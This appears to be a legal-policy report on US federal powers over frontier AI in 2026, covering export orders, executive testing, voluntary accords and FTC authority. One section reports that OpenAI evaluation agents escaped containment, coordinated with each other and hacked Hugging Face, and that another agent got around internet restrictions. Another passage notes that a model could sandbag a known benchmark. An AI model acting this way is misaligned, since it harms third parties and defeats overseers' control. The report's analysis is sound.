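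Another argument relies on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it could not easily dismiss the danger. But a distilled model imitates the original without containing its weights. Rebuilding a product from its outputs is also similar to reconstructing source code from object code, and BIS does not treat that possibility as enough. The reported jailbreak was about hacking rather than distillation, which would at most justify limits on customers who send enormous numbers of questions.

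Commerce could also have used BIS's controls on Americans' activities, which apply even when nothing is exported. BIS's January 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, extended these controls to some support for foreign military intelligence. Commerce could have used the rule to tell Anthropic not to serve particular organisations, but it could not plausibly have used it to cut off everyone outside the United States.

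The Treasury Department's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute either. Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that act protects the exchange of "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

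In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority over remote access, but the bill had not become law by early December. Rozenshtein says the House acted because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. Mayer Brown also infers that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority.

The inference is reasonable, but it would not be enough to win a case. One chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The bill is stronger evidence when combined with the three cloud opinions, because BIS and the House both appear to have understood the existing law the same way.

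Even if the bill becomes law, it will settle only part of the dispute. BIS would no longer have to treat a customer as if they had received the model itself, but it would still need grounds for controlling a particular model. The bill is also meant to extend export controls, not to set safety requirements for AI.

### The lawsuit, and what courts can review

Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

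Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and the emergency powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended before the court ruled on these arguments. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

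Legion would have had a difficult case even with good arguments about exports. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows that Congress exempted most functions under ECRA from the Act's judicial review provisions, so Legion could not simply ask the judge to decide whether Lutnick had acted reasonably.

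A company can still challenge a BIS order in court by claiming that it violates the Constitution, or that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave him. The second claim rarely succeeds, because the official's error usually has to be extreme. Commerce's reading of "release" looks wrong, but a judge might have called it an aggressive interpretation of a real power. The failure to identify an emerging technology first would have been a better target, since the statute is explicit about that step, though this argument would have defeated only one of the two legal grounds.

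In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on agency procedure, called the exemption's earlier version, in the previous export statute, unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. The Conference accepted that export controls were a sensitive area and wanted courts to burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress nevertheless wrote the exemption into ECRA in 2018.

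### An order without a standard or a hearing

ECRA requires BIS to offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but not before it sends an is-informed letter. To get a hearing, Anthropic would have had to break the order and wait for BIS to accuse it. If it had kept serving 1,000 foreign customers and BIS had treated each as a separate violation, the maximum civil fine would have been at least $374 million, and executives would have risked prison. These risks help explain why Anthropic obeyed and negotiated.

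Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had not put the order through an interagency review and did not need to. He said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licence applications. That may well be right for a letter based on the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not answer the objection to the ECRA ground, because Congress made an interagency process the first step in identifying an emerging technology.

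Lutnick's June letter also set no safety standard. It did not specify how many jailbreak attempts Anthropic's filters had to stop, or how much help with hacking its models could give. The four members of Congress asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access and who would decide. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he said he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, but Axios reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

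In a post of 30 June, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, says Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

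These measures may be sensible, but Anthropic agreed to them while the government was keeping the company's main new product off the market, and no regulation required its competitors to adopt them. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Commerce has not adopted the draft, and the next developer to receive a letter would have no right to be judged by it.

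Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether officials could compel the next developer to cooperate if it did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

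## Has voluntary testing become compulsory in practice?

Government testing became hard to refuse in the summer of 2026 for the few companies that train the most capable models, although no law required it. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, he described the tests as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later Commerce issued the export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was holding back a new model at officials' request. Critics call this a de facto licensing system, but it has no published criteria, and officials' leverage over developers depends partly on the threat of export controls that Commerce may have no authority to impose.

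### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of Defense acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The departments had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack, and to design a voluntary framework with developers for sharing models before release.

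The director of the NSA sets the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order is not entirely clear about whether the director also decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, says in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director does, and the order names nobody else to do it.

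Commerce has a small part in the process. The three departments had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, while they designed it. But Commerce is not among the offices that the NSA's director must consult before making a determination, and the order does not mention the Center. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that the Secretary of Commerce had been added to the list of officials to be consulted on the design.

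The other notable difference BGR identified was that the government's maximum access to a covered model fell from 90 days in the draft to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

Under the order, these 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe them as coming before public release, which can be much later. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and officials use the full 30 days, the partners could have it on 31 March. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between release to partners and release to the public, so a public launch in either April or July would be consistent with it.

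The developer and the government are supposed to choose the partners together. The partners, such as power companies or software makers, are meant to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and repair them before attackers get the same tool. The order gives no criteria for choosing between applicants.

Under the licensing clause in EO 14409, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence, though they could not have done so anyway without a statute. The clause does not take away any power that Congress has granted, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. The export order against Anthropic did not breach EO 14409, whatever its flaws under export law.

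Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer pressured to delay a launch could not sue on the ground that the president had called the process voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not say what the final version contained or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went over it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

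EO 14409 outlines the framework, which should explain how a developer can find out whether its model is covered and how officials will protect the model from leaks and theft while they have it. The framework should also cover the choice of trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be partners.

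Trump classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that leaving the framework unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to what he called "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. It is much harder to see why the public should not know who qualifies as a trusted partner, or what officials who find a problem on day 29 expect the developer to do.

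The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists complained that there were still no public criteria for trusted partners. It also criticised the NSA's role in both writing and marking the test, because nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. The Federation suggested using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors.

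The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would suit NIST, because it would write a standard and leave the decisions to others. A small security company that failed to get early access could at least see which criteria it had not met.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the White House offices for cyber policy and science asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on an unnamed source, said the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

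Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, 12 days after his first letter to Anthropic. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

Altman told his staff about the request the same day, as The Information first reported. He wrote in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

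The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. A developer that needs approval for each of its first customers, rather than merely telling officials who they are, cannot choose them freely, and Altman's memo suggests that OpenAI was in this position.

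Lutnick partly relaxed the Anthropic order the same day, so Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling their best models only to customers acceptable to the government. Anthropic was under a legal order that carried penalties, while OpenAI had received a request.

OpenAI said in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. It had agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

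The Center then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. However, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

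GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the government but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

### If OpenAI had refused

OpenAI could have launched on its original schedule without breaking any law. EO 14409 sets no penalty, and the two White House offices had no power to delay a product. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, one source said officials in Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. This account does not show which penalty, if any, the officials had in mind.

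Commerce's most obvious option was to send OpenAI an is-informed letter like the one it had sent Anthropic. The legal basis would probably have been just as weak, but OpenAI would have faced the same pressure to comply before challenging it, and might have had to switch the model off for everyone.

Agreeing was less disruptive for OpenAI. It kept about 20 customers, and officials had said they supported a wider launch soon unless the extra testing raised concerns. By then, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks with no return date. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably comply while believing that the government had no right to insist.

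### The argument that this is already licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards a new frontier model must meet, who may have early access and when the public may use it. None of the administration's steps amounts to licensing by itself, but together they have the same effect. The export order against Anthropic acts as a threat to every other developer, because they all saw what happened.

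Business lawyers have reached a similar practical conclusion. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described EO 14409 as "voluntary in form". HSF Kramer warned that developers who stay out of testing run a risk because of the possibility of sudden export controls, and suggested that negotiating might get better results than suing. These firms advise companies on their legal risks, so their warnings are good evidence of how companies see the pressure.

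The think tank is mainly worried about abuse. It imagines the administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. EO 14409 ties early access to secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and neither party's campaign fits those purposes well. But the Democrats could not enforce that limit in court. They might have a constitutional claim, but they would first have to find out who was on the list of partners.

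The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the government doing this without public rules or a court to appeal to. A drug company that wants FDA approval knows what kind of evidence to submit and can challenge a refusal, but OpenAI had neither advantage in June.

### The case that it is still voluntary

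The White House says that companies chose to take part. OpenAI partly supports this. According to Fortune (2026), it described its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. Altman said that a company selling powerful models widely needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, before EO 14409 existed.

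OpenAI's own tests gave some grounds for caution. In the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "critical", a danger level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI also said that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases.

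These reasons explain why OpenAI might want government testers to look at GPT-5.6, but not, or not very well, why it limited the release to 20 customers. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The company changed its plan because the government asked it to.

A better reason to doubt the word "licensing" is that a licence protects its holder. Once the FDA approves a drug, the company can sell it unless the agency withdraws approval through a legal process. Even an AI developer that cooperates fully has no such assurance. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before launch, according to HSF Kramer, and Commerce still acted against it three days after the release.

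Developers also cannot easily predict what officials will want. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger its launch, but Axios reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to around 20. Altman said in July that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next model to go more smoothly. The framework may have made testing smoother for companies inside the process, but other developers still have to guess what officials will require.

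The pressure may not last, either, because it works only while developers believe Commerce would send another letter. A court ruling against such a letter would remove much of the threat, and a future president could drop the process as easily as Trump dropped Biden's AI order. The threat is also weaker for developers that publish their models' weights, because export rules generally do not cover published weights. Officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meeting, but Axios' sources did not say what they decided.

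So far, giving the government early access to models has spread more widely than letting officials choose the first customers, which is a much larger concession. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July it had given the government access to a specialised cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. A large American developer with a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 would probably find it hard to refuse early access. Letting officials choose the first customers looks more like an improvised response to the events of June.

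### The White House accord

In September 2026 the administration asked the companies to police themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the Center.

The accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to have:

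- controls that monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and the auditor.

None of these commitments requires a company to show a model to the Center or wait for anyone's approval. A company that failed to hire an auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories did not ask Congress to turn the commitments into law and said only that this might make sense "over time".

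They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors normally may not agree on how fast to develop their products. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating in this way.

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put their controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The dates will make it easier to notice a company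 that falls behind, but the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

The Federal Trade Commission could penalize a developer that falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, treating the claim as an ordinary case of deceiving customers. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The other three leaders come from the intelligence services, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none of the four is from Commerce.

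## Can Commerce stop a dangerous training run or a release inside the United States?

The Department of Commerce almost certainly cannot stop a dangerous training run or release if the developer is American and keeps its model in the country. As of early December 2026, no statute lets Commerce halt a training run or forbid a domestic release because a model is dangerous, and a court would probably strike down a Commerce rule that did either. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI decided what to pause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and some states have binding powers over developers, but these mostly concern consumer harm, honesty and reporting.

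### From buying chips to an accident

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples employs only Americans, trains its model in Texas and sells access only to American customers. It can buy its 50,000 chips without an export licence. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, though, and Commerce has some influence over imports. Under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, it investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and the president can then restrict them, which could make the developer's chips more expensive or scarcer. Admitting chips only for developers with safe models would be hard to justify under the statute, because it covers threats from the imports themselves, such as dependence on foreign factories.

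Once training starts, Commerce could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask the developer about it, as BIS did in 2024. BIS could also investigate an employee who was knowingly helping a foreign weapons programme. But no Commerce official could order the developer to stop training, even if the developer's own tests showed halfway through that the model could help design a pathogen.

Developers often use a finished model themselves for weeks or months before selling it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Commerce has even less power over this internal use, because when American staff use a model on an American server, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything. A developer with foreign researchers is more exposed to export controls, since giving them the weights can count as an export. Executive Order 14409 does not cover internal use either, because its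 voluntary reviews are only meant to take place before a developer shares a model with outsiders.

Export law gives BIS almost nothing to regulate if a developer sells access only to verified Americans. Commerce still has practical leverage because few developers would accept such a small market. In June, Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, so an export order cut off everyone's access to two models. Publishing the weights would also make the model available to foreigners, but the export rules generally exclude published software.

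Finally, suppose the model breaks into a hospital's computers during an experiment. Nobody at Commerce has the job of investigating. NIST's power to enter an accident site covers buildings, and BIS would need a suspected export violation to investigate. The Justice Department prosecutes hacking, but the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break in intentionally. Intent would be hard to prove against engineers who never expected the attack.

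### A rule that the Center must test every model first

Commerce might try to close these gaps with a rule that no developer may release a frontier model in the United States until the Center has tested it. A developer that did not want to wait would sue, and the judge would first ask which statute authorised the rule.

None of Commerce's statutory powers clearly lets it stop a dangerous training run or a release inside the United States. NIST's statutes let it offer tests, ECRA covers exports, and the DPA's power to collect information does not extend to withholding permission for a run or release. Ball and Frazier (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Kicking the Tires*, a month before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. They doubted that the DPA could even compel a developer to hand over a model for vetting.

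They also dismissed the Communications Act of 1934. Section 606(c) of that act lets the president close or take over certain devices during a war or national emergency, including some that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this definition might cover many of the computers in a data centre. But no president has used the section, and it would be a very odd basis for a permanent testing rule. The power also belongs to the president, who would have to declare an emergency first.

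Commerce would probably have to rely on vague statutory language, such as the authority in NIST's founding act to take "all actions necessary and appropriate". Until 2024 it would have had some help from *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge to a Commerce rule that made herring boats pay for government observers, although the statute did not clearly authorise this. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive and must respect any discretion Congress has actually granted.

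*Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and BIS's work under ECRA is mostly exempt from court review under that act. Commerce would therefore have a reason to issue the rule through BIS. The developer would then face the same demanding standard that Legion faced in June. But using an export statute to control sales from a Texas company to an Ohio company might well exceed Commerce's authority flagrantly enough to meet that standard.

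The rule would also face the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named and applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had traditionally based these limits on equipment or practices that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits so strict that owners would have had to shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled that a vague phrase in a little-used section did not clearly authorise such an important decision.

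A federal veto over AI releases looks similar. NIST has never licensed a product in its 125 years, and the companies affected are among the most valuable in the country. Judges would look at the power Commerce was claiming, even though Commerce could fairly describe the burden as modest, with perhaps half a dozen developers each waiting a few weeks. If "necessary and appropriate" allowed a 30-day wait, Commerce would struggle to explain why it did not also allow a ban.

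Even if the rule survived, it would not stop a dangerous release, because it requires a test but does not require the model to pass. The Center could report that a model gives real help to a bioterrorist, and the developer could still release it. To prevent this, Commerce would have to add a minimum passing standard to the rule, and so claim even broader power.

The White House has a better chance of imposing tests through federal contracts. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts generally let a president attach contract conditions that have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. The president could tell agencies to buy AI only from developers that submit every new model for review. A company could avoid the condition by giving up its federal business. Most of the officials who write procurement rules work outside Commerce.

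Ball and Frazier would keep the tests voluntary and focus on preparation. If the Center found that an upcoming model could threaten important computer systems, it would tell the cybersecurity agency CISA, which could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help states, hospitals and companies find and repair their weaknesses. This would help against hacking, because defenders can patch their software, but they could do much less in three weeks to prepare for a biological weapon.

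### Would a release rule restrict speech?

The developer could also argue that the rule violates the First Amendment. In the best-known precedent, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an arms-export licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued, and a federal court in California agreed in 1996 that source code is a form of speech. He won again on appeal in 1999. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

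Mark and Scher use the case to distinguish between the parts of an AI model. In their view, training algorithms are probably protected as speech because engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with each other. Weights are probably not protected, since nobody can read them in that way. A model's answers are likely to count as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions, but if Mark and Scher are right, a control on releasing weights would be easier to defend than one on publishing research or on a chatbot's answers.

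If a court found that releasing a model was speech, the Commerce rule would be a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. Courts are most hostile to direct bans on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the opinion that Mark and Scher treat as the standard, the government would have had to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order forbidding one named developer from ever publishing its weights might face the same test and, like the Wisconsin order, would become pointless once somebody leaked them.

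Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems with proper safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards for officials, prompt decisions, the applicant's right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. Commerce's rule has no criteria for an adequate test and no deadline, so the Center could block a release by never finishing its tests. Commerce could fix this with a 30-day limit and a published list of tests. If BIS issued the rule under ECRA, the restrictions on court review would create another problem.

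A judge would also ask whether the rule was aimed at the text a model produces or the actions it takes. Testing whether an agent can break into a server looks like regulation of conduct. Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a virus is harder to call conduct, because the danger lies in the text. If the judge treated the rule as aimed at text, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government might succeed, since in 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that either group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States.

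Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. That seems right if Congress creates the system and limits it to severe dangers. Commerce's rule would more likely fail because no statute authorizes it, in which case a judge would not need to decide whether model weights are speech.

### Emergency powers and the supply-chain order

A president who needed to act quickly might invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind the unfinished rule for cloud providers, and delegate the work to Commerce.

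IEEPA is about foreign threats, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows how closely judges now read it. Trump had used the act to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. It lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not read that word as including a power to tax. The Court contrasted IEEPA with section 232, which gives the president broad discretion and explicitly mentions duties.

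Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Because no majority applied the doctrine to emergency laws, a government lawyer could still argue that it doesn't apply to them.

The tariff ruling does not prevent a ban on AI transactions, because IEEPA lists "prevent or prohibit" among the president's powers. But the president may use those powers only if the emergency comes from a threat that originates mainly outside the United States and the transaction involves property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A sale from the Texas developer to a customer in Ohio does not obviously meet either condition.

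The government could argue that IEEPA applies because foreign hackers might use the model and foreign investors own part of many AI companies. The risk from hackers is a good reason to restrict foreign customers. Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI suggested that IEEPA might support safety tests before an American laboratory sells its service abroad. But that risk does little to justify restricting customers inside the United States. The argument about investors is too broad, since it would subject most large American companies to emergency powers whenever a foreigner bought shares. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Legion raised in its lawsuit, would be a further obstacle.

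Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed under IEEPA in May 2019, lets Commerce block dealings inside the United States in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. Commerce used this authority in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

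The order targets imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries, so Harvard Law Review calls it an ill-fitting basis for the June action against Anthropic. Commerce could plausibly use the order to prohibit DeepSeek from selling a hacking agent to American companies through its own website, but could not use it against an identical agent from OpenAI.

### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

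Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an attacker got into its systems through a malicious dataset and reached some internal data and credentials. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It found no sign that the attacker had altered any public model or dataset. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose AI agents had carried out the attack.

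On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. KQED reports that the company had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, gave more detail on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, says the company blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security and traced the agents' behaviour back to May.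 ("Alignment" means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends.)

So the victim and the developer did most of the investigating, with help from outside researchers. OpenAI also decided what to pause and for how long. It said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a Press Trust of India report that month. These pauses were substantial, but OpenAI could have ended them at any time.

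The federal response was much lighter. On 23 July, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. At a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte said the breach showed how urgent the Center's work was (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios. A congressional investigation can expose a company's mistakes, but a senator cannot order the company to stop training.

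Commerce does not appear to have ordered OpenAI to do anything after the company's agents broke into a real company, although a month earlier it had blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models over a reported jailbreak. One possible explanation is that export controls were an obvious, if doubtful, tool against a product with foreign customers, whereas the breach came from an experiment inside OpenAI. Commerce may also have been satisfied with OpenAI's own response, or less inclined to act against that company. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

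Commerce had a few options. The Center could have asked to examine the agents under its agreement with OpenAI. BIS could have used the DPA to demand information about the company's security. It could also have required licences for OpenAI's foreign researchers to work with the weights, which might have disrupted the research badly enough to amount to a pause. If the agents had sent controlled attack software to a server abroad, BIS could have investigated an illegal export, but the server's location has very little to do with how dangerous the agents were.

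The hypothetical testing rule would not have helped either. It applies when a developer releases a model, and the agents got out while OpenAI was still testing them.

### What the FTC can do

The FTC, which is separate from Commerce, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires an export, so the FTC can act against a purely domestic developer.

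The FTC has used these words to regulate a technical subject before. In a series of data security cases, it argued that failing to protect customers' information was unfair. Most of the companies settled and agreed to follow security practices and accept outside audits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the FTC could bring similar cases against developers that release models without reasonable precautions. In some settlements, the FTC has made companies delete models that they had trained on illegally collected data. It can also order companies to provide confidential information for an industry study without accusing them of anything.

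This gives the FTC more power over a domestic developer than Commerce has, but that power is poorly suited to the worst dangers. The agency normally acts after a practice has started, one company at a time, and usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. The Hugging Face breach would be an awkward case because the victim was another business rather than an OpenAI customer. The FTC would have an easier case if OpenAI had told its customers that its test environment was secure when it knew otherwise. A case about weapons would be even further from the agency's experience.

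The FTC is investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have been the original reason for it.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. MLex (2026) quotes Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, who said these laws are "most flexible" when attorneys general use them. Alabama's statute, for example, ends by banning any other "unconscionable" practice in trade or commerce. A state could try to apply such a ban to reckless testing, though a developer would have had little warning of what it prohibited.

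### State frontier laws

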